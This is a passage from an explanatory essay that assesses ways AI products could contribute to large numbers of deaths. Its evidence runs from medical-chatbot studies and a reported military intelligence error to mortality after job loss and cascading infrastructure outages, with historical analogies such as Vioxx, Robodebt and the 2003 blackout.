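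The models, which dated from 2024, already had enough medical knowledge to diagnose nearly every case. The failures happened in conversation, when people left out symptoms or didn't pick the right suggestion from several. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but a more capable model would help with these failures only if it asked better questions.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, underestimated the urgency of some emergencies even when clinicians wrote the case descriptions. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 such cases and varied the details to get 960 answers. It rated 52 per cent of the emergencies as less urgent than the clinicians had. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but in some cases of a life-threatening complication of diabetes it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. The researchers chose the cases to stress the system,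 so 52 per cent is not the error rate for ordinary users.

McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and compared the answers with 13 clinicians' judgements of how risky each question was. ChatGPT and Claude reliably declined to answer the most dangerous questions directly and answered the harmless ones. The chatbots were inconsistent on questions in between.

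Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from Kenya, where OpenAI and the clinic company Penda Health studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in 2025. Clinicians who had an AI tool checking their work made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study didn't find a clear difference in patient outcomes. OpenAI also sells the underlying model, and the tool advised clinicians rather than patients, so the study is weak evidence about people who use a chatbot alone. Still, if even a small part of that improvement carried over to places with few doctors, the lives saved could easily outnumber the known deaths.

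### Vioxx

Critch and Russell think that society will eventually have to regulate algorithms as it regulates food and drugs. That would be an improvement, but a regulated product can still reach many people before it is withdrawn. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and more than 80 million people had taken it by the time its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004.

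There had been a warning in a trial of about 8,000 patients that Merck published in November 2000. In that trial, 0.4 per cent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial couldn't settle the matter because nobody in it took a placebo. A later trial settled it by comparing Vioxx with a placebo. It found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. Merck then withdrew the drug, nearly four years after the first trial was published.

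Nobody could count the dead directly, because heart attacks are common and a Vioxx heart attack looks like any other. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues (2005) estimated the toll in the *Lancet* by combining the number of prescriptions, the normal rate of heart disease and the relative risks from Merck's trials. In simplified form,

extra cases = years of use × normal yearly rate × (relative risk − 1)

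Graham and colleagues estimated that there were 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The number of deaths depends on the share of those cases that were fatal. They cited a national figure of 44 per cent, which gives about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. In the Californian medical records they analysed, 27 per cent of cases were fatal, which gives about 24,000 to 38,000 deaths.

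There were other reasons to dispute the estimate. The placebo trial found similar numbers of deaths in both groups, but with only 2,586 patients it was too small to rule out a difference. Merck maintained that the risk rose only after 18 months of use, which would have meant most patients faced no added risk, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected that claim in 2006. Vioxx also caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen, and the estimate doesn't subtract any lives this saved.

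Doctors prescribed Vioxx one patient at a time, yet even 24,000 deaths would be nearly 500 times the threshold in California's law. The case makes it quite believable that a widely used product could kill tens of thousands of people before anyone stopped it. It doesn't make it likely that chatbots are killing that many, because Vioxx roughly doubled the rate of a very common disease and no one has shown that a chatbot does anything similar.

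Such an effect would be harder to detect in a chatbot than it was in Vioxx. Every Vioxx tablet contained the same drug, pharmacies recorded who received it, and researchers could compare it with a placebo. A chatbot gives different people different advice, its maker may replace the model every few weeks, and the records belong to the company. The problem would be easier to fix, though, because a company can change every copy on its servers within about a day.

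### Robodebt

People can also die because of advice given to someone else. An official who trusts a faulty system may follow its advice and take action against thousands of people who have never used the product and can't switch it off.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did this without modern AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government looked for people who had received too much in welfare payments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. But many people on welfare earn money for only part of the year. Somebody who earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government treated this as undeclared income and demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, often with payslips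 from years before.

Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. The automated system could handle 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

The government's welfare department told the Australian Senate that 2,030 people died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving a first letter from the scheme. It gave no causes of death, and some of these people would have died anyway. A Royal Commission that reported in 2023 examined individual suicides but gave no total. Goedecke guesses that the scheme caused at least three deaths and plausibly tens or hundreds, but probably not 2,000. The evidence supports the lower end of that range much better than the upper end.

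The scheme's faults were known early. By early 2017 newspapers were reporting false debts and a suicide, and that year a tribunal member ruled that the method had no legal basis. But the government kept the scheme going until November 2019, shortly before it conceded in court that a debt raised in this way was unlawful. In Critch and Russell's terms, the scheme went from being worse than expected to being a case of wilful indifference.

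Goedecke raises the objection that a government is at fault if it makes bad policy with the help of AI. The government is to blame, but the AI can still be a cause of the harm. Ministers were responsible for Robodebt, yet the software let them pursue as many people in a week as their staff had pursued in a year. Goedecke thinks a likely first AI disaster is a scheme like Robodebt, run by an AI agent, that wrongly evicts people or denies them health cover.

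### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It reported that an intelligence analyst had used a chatbot for a report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response.

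An analyst had given a chatbot secret signals intelligence and details of the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Officers treated it like any other report, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which retells CNN's account. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and called off the operation.

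The second use of AI may have been as important as the first, because an answer that looks doubtful in a chat window looks like the work of a trained analyst once it is in the usual format. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has said what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error.

The story rests on CNN's four anonymous sources, however many outlets repeat it, and only two of them described the boarding party. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* carries a news agency's version that adds no new source. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the Hawaii-based command that the intelligence came from didn't respond to CNN's questions. TechRadar's headline also exaggerates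 the story by referring to "nuclear arms on board", when CNN reported components.

Three Democratic senators with senior roles in overseeing intelligence and defence have called for inspectors general to investigate. They take the report seriously, but their letter relies on public reporting and refers only to a "potential AI-hallucination". Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* says the material they released doesn't independently establish what happened. The newsletter Big Technology later cited the episode as a sign that AI could spark a war, but it offered no new evidence. The report is plausible and comes from a serious news organisation, but the government has neither confirmed nor denied it in public.

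The senators' letter also mentions a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed nearly 200 children and adults in February 2026, according to the news agency Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). The senators cite public reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data. But CNN had earlier reported that commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. If so, people had the information they needed to prevent the strike, and present evidence does not justify counting these deaths as caused by AI.

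The military has adopted these tools quickly. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give advanced AI to the department's three million personnel, as The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports. More than 1.3 million of them used its GenAI.mil service within five months, according to TechRadar. Officials told CNN there was no single set of rules for using AI, and some said analysts were under pressure to produce reports faster. One source said similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

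It is much less clear that boarding the ship would have led to war. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no war. However, the two governments had argued for weeks before China agreed to that search. In 2026, by CNN's account, the aircraft were in the air before anyone had checked the report properly.

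## Could rapid job loss kill people on a large scale?

An AI product can also harm people who never use it, because their employer may buy it and lay them off. The argument that this could cause mass death is roughly as follows. Companies replace workers faster than the workers can find comparable jobs. The workers lose their wages and, in the United States, often their health insurance. The government collects less tax just as more people need help. Some of them then die from suicide, drugs, alcohol or an illness they can't afford to treat, and more might die if the crisis leads to riots or armed conflict.

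Researchers have measured most of these steps in earlier waves of job loss, so the evidence is better than it is for chatbot advice. It is also more confusing, because people who lose a long-held job become more likely to die, yet the total number of deaths often falls in a recession.

### Citrini's scenario and Citadel's reply

The best-known recent account of an AI jobs crisis is CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the memo, companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI, which lets them lay off more. The laid-off workers spend less, so the firms that sell to them also cut staff and buy AI. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 per cent and US share prices have fallen 38 per cent. Federal revenue, which comes mostly from taxes on people's pay, is 12 per cent below forecast. A product manager who used to earn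 $180,000 a year now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Protesters blockade the offices of AI companies for three weeks.

The memo describes no deaths, and CitriniResearch calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The unemployment rate in the scenario is only slightly higher than the 10 per cent the United States reached in October 2009.

Two days after the memo appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) published a reply by Frank Flight, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Flight pointed out that unemployment was 4.28 per cent, job postings for software engineers were up 11 per cent from a year earlier, and daily use of AI at work was not accelerating. He expects companies to adopt AI slowly. If they automated quickly, he thinks demand for computing would raise its price until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks.

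Employment figures from early 2026 cannot refute a scenario about 2028, so Fortune (2026) was too generous when it wrote that Citadel "systematically debunks" the scenario.

Both documents come from people with money at stake. CitriniResearch is an investment research firm, and Alap Shah, who co-wrote the memo, is an investor and former Citadel analyst, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. Citadel Securities makes its money from trading. The memo may have moved prices, since Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly attributes that week's market dip to it. Citadel's reply doesn't predict any deaths either.

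The two sides disagree most about demand. Flight correctly argues that if a country's output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. But the increase could come from building data centres while households buy less food and medicine. Deaths depend on what households can afford, and the two documents disagree less about that than they seem to. Flight accepts that workers' share of income could collapse if AI could replace nearly all of them cheaply. He expects democratic governments to step in before that does too much damage, whereas in Citrini's memo politicians are still arguing over a response.

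### Employment in early 2026

The employment figures from early 2026 support Flight. US employers added 130,000 jobs in January, nearly twice as many as forecasters expected, according to Citadel Securities' *Outpacing Change* (2026). Job postings for software engineers also rose, but this is less significant than it seems because they had fallen steeply after 2022.

Younger workers were having a harder time, which UBS's *Daily update* attributed to slower hiring rather than AI. But the two are hard to separate, since a company that needs fewer junior staff because of AI can stop recruiting. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in 2025 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen since late 2022, relative to employment in less exposed jobs.

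All these figures predate most of the AI models released in 2026, and they show no mass layoffs. Most of the research on mortality covers people who lost established jobs, not graduates who never got one.

### Laid-off men in Pennsylvania

In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter followed 21,573 men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979. Between 1980 and 1986, about a third left firms that had shrunk by at least 30 per cent. The researchers matched the men's earnings records to national death records up to 2006, then compared the men who left with similar men who had not lost their jobs in this way.

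The displaced men's death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the first years after the layoff. The gap narrowed but was still 10 to 15 per cent twenty years later. If that gap lasted for the rest of their lives, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years sooner on average. Men close to retirement when they lost their jobs showed little effect.

Firms may lay off their sickest workers first, which could make job loss look deadlier than it is. To deal with this, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared everyone at shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with workers at stable firms. Mortality was still higher at the shrinking firms. Their main estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out men who died in the year of a mass layoff.

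The men's earnings fell by about 40 per cent in the first year and were still 15 to 20 per cent lower in the long run. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower earnings could explain between half and three-quarters of the long-run rise in mortality. They suspect that acute stress caused many of the early deaths, but they had no data on health insurance or family life.

European studies give mixed results. Sullivan and von Wachter report that researchers in Sweden found higher mortality among men for up to four years after their workplaces closed, and that others in Norway found a somewhat higher risk of death after plants downsized. A Finnish study found no such effect. The results may be mixed because European workers usually keep their health insurance when they lose a job and tend to lose less income.

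### An illustration: 10 million displaced workers

If unemployment rose from 4.28 to 10.2 per cent, as in Citrini's scenario, about 10 million more Americans would be out of work. Suppose that 0.4 per cent of them would normally die in a year. This is close to the rate among the Pennsylvanian men who had not been displaced, which was 0.37 per cent between 1987 and 1993. Normally, then, 40,000 of the 10 million would die. A rise of 50 to 100 per cent adds

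10,000,000 × 0.004 × 0.5 = 20,000 deaths

to

10,000,000 × 0.004 × 1.0 = 40,000 deaths

in a year. If the rate stayed that high for five years, there would be 100,000 to 200,000 extra deaths.

Office workers are generally better paid and healthier than factory workers, so their normal death rate may be lower. For illustration, the last column of the table uses a rate half as high.

| Rise in death rate | Where it comes from | Extra deaths a year at 0.4% | Extra deaths a year at 0.2% |
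|---|---|---|---|
| None | The Finnish study | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to 15% | Pennsylvania, after 20 years | 4,000 to 6,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| 50 to 100% | Pennsylvania, first years | 20,000 to 40,000 | 10,000 to 20,000 |

The figure in the middle row is too low for workers who have since grown old, because older people have a higher risk of death, and 10 to 15 per cent of that risk is a larger number.

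The highest figure is only a little over 1 per cent of the roughly three million deaths in the United States each year, but it is 800 times the threshold in California's law.

The calculation assumes that everyone who loses a job is like the men in Pennsylvania, and most aren't. US employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, and many of them soon find similar work. The Pennsylvania men had held stable jobs for at least six years and lost them in a severe local recession. Nearly two-thirds of them had worked in steel or other heavy manufacturing.

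### Would office workers fare better?

Office workers might cope better than steelworkers. Many have savings, a degree and a partner who also earns, and they can look for work in more places. CitriniResearch imagines high earners spending as usual for two or three quarters after losing their jobs. This would give them time to find work and the government time to act.

On the other hand, a steelworker in 1982 could at least in principle retrain for a desk job. If AI reduces demand for most kinds of mental work at once, a dismissed accountant can't solve the problem by becoming a programmer. The fall in income could also be much larger than it was in Pennsylvania, as it is for the product manager who becomes an Uber driver. In Sullivan and von Wachter's data, a man who earned 1 per cent less had a death rate about 0.5 per cent higher. If we extend this relationship to the product manager, her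 death rate changes by a factor of

(45,000 / 180,000)^(−0.5) = 2

so her risk of dying doubles. But this takes a correlation among Pennsylvanian men and applies it to a woman in California whose income has fallen by three-quarters. Sullivan and von Wachter don't claim that low earnings caused all of the difference in their own data, and the association was 40 to 50 per cent weaker in most of their comparisons between groups of workers.

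They also couldn't study women, because too few held such stable jobs in the 1970s. This is a serious gap, since women do a large share of office work. Limited evidence suggests that women might not be safer than men. *Ecological factors associated with suicide mortality among non-Hispanic whites* compares 704 local labour markets and finds fewer suicides where more people work in manufacturing. The association was stronger for working-age women than for men. This doesn't show that factory jobs prevent suicide, because those places may differ in many other ways.

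### Robots, car plants and overdoses

Studies of whole areas include people who never had one of the lost jobs, such as laid-off workers' families and the owners of shops where those workers spent their wages. O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022), in *Death by Robots*, studied industrial robots in the United States between 1993 and 2007. To separate the effect of robots from that of local decline, they used differences in automation that local conditions are unlikely to have caused. More robots led to more deaths among men and women aged 45 to 54. Deaths from overdose, suicide, homicide and heart disease increased, although the pattern varied by age and sex.

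Each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight extra deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54 and four per 100,000 women of the same age, according to an article by Penn LDI, a health research institute to which Venkataramani belongs. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the United States added about one robot per 1,000 workers over the period. By the end of the period, roughly 22 million men and 22 million women were in this age group, so the robots would account for about 2,600 extra deaths a year.

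Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots eliminated about 400,000 jobs, while Penn LDI cites a figure of 750,000. That makes one extra death a year in this age group alone for every 150 to 280 lost jobs, compared with one for every 250 to 500 in the illustration. The comparison is very rough, but it suggests that some of the people who died had not lost a job to a robot themselves. They might have had to accept lower wages, or lived in a town in decline.

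Deaths may also rise years after the layoffs. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) compared US manufacturing counties where a car plant closed between 1999 and 2016 with counties where the plants stayed open. Five years after a closure, the opioid death rate was 85 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, or 8.6 more deaths per 100,000 people. A government that counted only first-year deaths would have missed most of this increase.

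These closures happened while doctors were prescribing opioids freely and, later, while fentanyl was spreading. The same layoffs would probably have killed fewer people in a country without an opioid epidemic, but it is unclear how many fewer.

Automation also has some health benefits. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, a 2022 working paper, linked a typical difference in exposure to robots (one standard deviation) to 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers, but deaths from drugs and alcohol were higher in the more exposed areas. Office work causes few injuries, so replacing it with software would bring much less of this benefit.

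### Why deaths can fall in a recession

The Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 seems to have lowered the death rate in the United States, although a severe recession should raise it if job loss kills people. *Lives vs. Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo, Schilbach and Zhang, 2024) compared areas where unemployment rose sharply with areas where it rose less. It estimates that the recession reduced the age-adjusted death rate by 2.3 per cent a year, and that the effect lasted at least ten years.

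About 2.4 million Americans died in 2007, so a 2.3 per cent reduction means roughly 55,000 fewer deaths a year. Three-quarters of the reduction was among elderly people, most of whom had no job to lose. They could still benefit from the slump because factories and traffic produced less air pollution, which Finkelstein and colleagues think was an important reason for the fall in deaths.

This is compatible with the findings from Pennsylvania. The change in total deaths is

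J × m × r − B × s

Here J is the number of displaced workers, m is their normal death rate, and r is the proportion by which that rate rises. B is the normal number of deaths among everyone else, and s is the proportion by which those deaths fall.

During the Great Recession, the number of unemployed Americans rose by about 7 million. At the rates used in the illustration, that would mean 14,000 to 28,000 extra deaths. For total deaths to fall by 55,000, deaths among the other 300 million people would have to fall by about 69,000 to 83,000, or around 3 per cent. Total deaths can therefore fall even if job loss greatly increases the risk for people who become unemployed.

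Sullivan and von Wachter add that an ordinary worker loses little lifetime income in a recession and may gain some free time. But a worker who loses a long-held job suffers a large, permanent loss of income, and after a few years usually works as much as before for less money.

During the Great Depression, US death rates fell for almost all ages between 1930 and 1933, even as unemployment climbed above 20 per cent (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009). Suicides increased, but not by enough to reverse the trend. This is strong evidence that mass unemployment doesn't always lead to mass death, though it doesn't show that the Depression was good for people.

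An AI jobs crisis might not bring the same benefits as a recession, when fewer people die because the economy produces and pollutes less. In Citrini's scenario, output keeps growing for a while after the layoffs begin, and data centres need a lot of electricity. If that electricity came from coal or gas, the air might not get cleaner. Less commuting should reduce pollution a little. The offset would probably be smaller than in 2009, and J × m × r could be as large or larger.

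### Russia after 1991

Russia shows how deadly an economic collapse can be. About 1.69 million Russians died in 1991 and 2.30 million in 1994, an increase of 36 per cent. Ageing explains only a small part of the increase. Men's life expectancy fell from 63.8 years in 1990 to 57.7 in 1994, mostly because more working-age men died of heart disease, injuries and other causes linked to heavy drinking.

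This is the best historical evidence that an economic upheaval in an industrial country can kill hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stops it. But it is less clear how many of those deaths resulted from job loss.

Stuckler, King and McKee (2009) argued in the *Lancet* that rapid privatisation was partly to blame for higher death rates in formerly communist countries. They compared these countries between 1989 and 2002, and defined mass privatisation as transferring at least a quarter of large state firms to private owners within two years. Mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in death rates among working-age men. The proposed explanation was that many workers had relied on their employer for housing and medical care as well as wages, which is close to the argument about AI.

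Economists soon challenged this. Earle and Gehlbach found that the association disappeared if they allowed for a short delay between privatisation and its effects, or for existing mortality trends in each country. Azarova and colleagues (2017) later avoided some of the problems of comparing whole countries by studying Russian towns that depended on a single industry. Working-age men in towns that privatised quickly had a death rate 13 per cent higher than men in towns that privatised slowly. This gives some support to Stuckler and colleagues, although the statistical uncertainty ranges from almost no difference to about 26 per cent.

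Even if both estimates are right, they explain only part of Russia's mortality crisis, and alcohol probably explains more. In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign that sharply reduced drinking, and deaths fell. The campaign ended a few years later, and vodka became much cheaper relative to other goods in the 1990s. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013) conclude that the end of the campaign accounts for a large share of the crisis. On this view, some of the men who died in 1993 would have died in the late 1980s if there had been no campaign.

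Unemployment itself matches the changes in mortality poorly. It was only about 8 per cent in Russia in 1994, because many firms kept their workers and paid them late or very little. In Poland it was about 16 per cent, yet life expectancy was rising. Russian mortality also improved between 1994 and 1998 while the economy kept shrinking.

We therefore can't predict from the Russian crisis what would happen if AI put 10 million office workers out of a job. But the crisis suggests that the death toll would be much higher if wages, public services and the price of a dangerous drug all collapsed at the same time.

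### Benefits, insurance and public money

Government help seems to reduce the harm considerably. In the robot study, more generous unemployment benefits and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) reduced the effect of automation on suicides and overdoses among middle-aged men, according to Penn LDI. A related brief by Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien, *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, also concludes that a stronger safety net reduces the harm.

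Health insurance can prevent deaths by itself. Miller, Johnson and Wherry (2021) compared US states that expanded Medicaid from 2014 with states that didn't. Among people aged 55 to 64 who were likely to benefit from the expansion, the yearly death rate fell by about 9 per cent. This suggests that going without insurance endangers a laid-off worker in poor health, even if the layoff causes no stress.

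Many laid-off Americans can keep their employer's health plan for up to 18 months, but they usually have to pay the whole premium themselves. Those who become poor enough may qualify for Medicaid. But a law Congress passed in 2025 will require many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, starting in January 2027 in most states. States can ask for an exemption for areas with very high unemployment. Without one, someone whose job was automated might lose Medicaid because they couldn't find another job.

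When job loss is sudden and obvious, a government can replace lost wages within weeks if it wants to. US unemployment reached 14.8 per cent in April 2020, during the covid pandemic, and Congress had already passed a huge package of benefits in late March. Suicides fell by about 3 per cent that year, while overdose deaths rose by about 30 per cent, but the pandemic changed so much else that neither figure isolates the effect of unemployment. Citrini also mentions the large deficits of that period, and worries that voters accepted them only because everybody expected the emergency to end.

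A shortage of public money could eventually kill people who had kept their jobs. Walsh and colleagues (2022) calculated that about 335,000 more people died in Great Britain between 2012 and 2019 than earlier trends predicted, and they blamed government spending cuts. This estimate is much larger than any in the illustration, but it is less certain. Death rates also began falling more slowly in several other rich countries at about the same time, so some of the deaths would probably have happened without the cuts.

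The worst effects might be in countries that can't borrow as easily as the United States. Citrini's scenario includes a collapse in India's exports of software services, which Citrini puts at more than $200 billion a year, roughly 5 per cent of the economy. Baird, Friedman and Schady (2011) studied 59 developing countries and found that when income per person fell by 1 per cent, between 0.24 and 0.40 more babies died per 1,000 births. India has about 23 million births a year. If it lost 5 per cent of its income and the same relationship held, about 28,000 to 46,000 more babies would die in a year.

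This estimate is probably too high, because India is richer now than most of the countries in that study were, and its government would presumably respond. Still, it is about as large as the estimate for 10 million displaced Americans, and the parents of the babies who died might never have worked in an office.

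## Could failing AI systems bring down services that keep people alive?

AI could also cause deaths by disrupting electricity, water, hospitals or emergency services, which people need whether or not they use AI. Ordinary software failures have already caused such disruption. On 14 August 2003, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working and the operators didn't notice. Three of the company's high-voltage lines then sagged into trees and cut out. Without alarms, the operators did nothing to relieve the remaining lines, which overloaded and cut out too. Soon after 4 pm, the failure spread across eight US states and Ontario within minutes, and about 50 million people lost power.

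About 90 more people than usual died in New York City during the blackout, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) cites an official estimate that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Both figures are above the thresholds in California's law, though the law wouldn't cover this kind of accident. Nobody has traced a comparable disaster to a cognitive AI product, but such products could make these failures more likely or harder to repair.

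### One fault in many places

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. The update made CrowdStrike's program look for a 21st value when it had only 20, which crashed about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

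The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed fewer than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. Tully and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025) found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose networks they could observe from outside. They didn't measure harm to patients, and CrowdStrike disputed their findings. The company had sent updates of this kind to all its customers at once, and has since begun releasing them in stages.

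The CrowdStrike outage was a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component. Engineers use a simple formula to estimate how much sharing matters. Suppose a hospital has a main system and a backup, and each fails on a given day with probability p. If a share β of those failures come from something both systems use, the chance of losing both is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

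If a hospital relies on two systems that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the systems share nothing, it loses both about once in a million days. If 10 per cent of each system's failures have a shared cause that disables both, it loses both about once in 10,000 days, which is 100 times as often. A hospital that buys two AI products from different companies may not know that both rely on the same underlying model.

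CrowdStrike's program was not a cognitive AI product, but researchers had already raised the same worry about AI. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) covers large general-purpose models that other products depend on. It warns that if such a model became essential to much of the economy, its unexpected failure could cause "a sudden collapse in living standards and political instability". The warning is one sentence long and includes no estimate of deaths. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) similarly argues that an error in a leading model could halt an industry. It raises the question of whether some critical systems should be off-limits to these models, and suggests requiring developers to invest in safety in proportion to the risk, much as banks must hold capital.

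### Failures that spread faster than people can react

A failure can also spread to working components. Suppose ten servers each run at 80 per cent of capacity. If two fail, the other eight take over their work and run at 100 per cent. If a third fails, the remaining seven would have to run at 114 per cent, so they fail too.

Something like this happened to Microsoft on 12 November 2026. According to Barik's *Microsoft global outage*, several of its email servers became unavailable and their work overloaded the others. Engineers restarted the failed servers, but some stopped responding again when traffic returned. enikos.gr's *Microsoft* reports one academic's suggestion that automated health checks worsened the outage by taking working servers out of service. This is plausible, but he based it on Microsoft's public statements.

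The Microsoft outage lasted more than 20 hours. In Britain, staff on the 111 and 999 phone lines couldn't pass on patients' details in the usual way, according to 24 Chasa's *Сривът на Microsoft блокира комуникациите на болници, училища и държавни институции*. A union said that calls about life-threatening conditions were unaffected, which suggests that sending ambulances to those patients didn't depend on email.

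Automated systems can also cause trouble by reacting to one another. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. A report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced much of the fall to a program selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program was set to make up 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and began selling them rapidly to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

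An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Prosecutors later charged a British trader with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders, so the program may not have been the only cause. Still, the regulators' account shows how programs that each follow a sensible rule can together produce a bad result. AI agents that buy fuel, medicine or electricity for different companies could conceivably do the same.

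An electricity grid is harder to pause, because supply has to match demand all the time. When voltage rose too high in Spain on 28 April 2025, generators disconnected automatically to prevent damage. This pushed the voltage up further, and the grid in mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than half a minute, too fast for any operator to diagnose and fix the problem.

### The outages of November 2026

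In the week after Microsoft's failure, US air traffic control, several banks, Apple and the National Security Agency also had outages. Some of these may have been connected to AI, but nobody has shown that an AI system was running the equipment that failed.

AI models now find security flaws in software very quickly, and attackers can use similar models to exploit those flaws. Companies therefore rush to install fixes, known as patches. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that there are too many updates to test each one fully.

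If this explanation is right, rapid release can bring down a service even when AI doesn't control it. The AI finds real flaws, and people then patch critical systems faster than they can check the patches. Steinhauer expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. He compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse.

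The evidence for this explanation is mostly second-hand. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug and the NSA blamed routine maintenance, according to *‘It’s not fine’* (L.A. Times, 2026). Either could be describing a bad patch, but not necessarily. Officials also contradicted one another. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him blaming new technology "on top of really old computer systems".

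The most dangerous of these failures happened on 13 November, when a technician in Arkansas forced through the installation of a router (a device that directs network traffic) without knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. This flooded the air traffic control network with messages, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. The failure affected 17 of the 22 regional control centres, but some radio and radar still worked and about 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*.

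The FAA could respond to the failure by keeping planes on the ground, and controllers could still guide the ones in the air. That second safeguard depends on people keeping skills they may rarely use. A study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in the *Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, suggests that such skills can fade quickly. After four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that spots growths in the bowel, doctors working without it found growths in 22 per cent of patients, compared with 28 per cent before. The two groups of patients may have differed, so this isn't conclusive. But if controllers or nurses lost skills in the same way, switching off a faulty AI system would no longer return a service to normal.

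### How many people die in a blackout?

Researchers usually measure the toll of a blackout in excess deaths. Anderson and Bell estimated that during the 2003 blackout in New York, deaths from accidents rose by about 122 per cent and deaths from other causes by 25 per cent compared with other days. The rise in deaths from other causes matters more for the total, because far more people die of illness than of accidents. The death rate stayed high for the rest of the month, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*.

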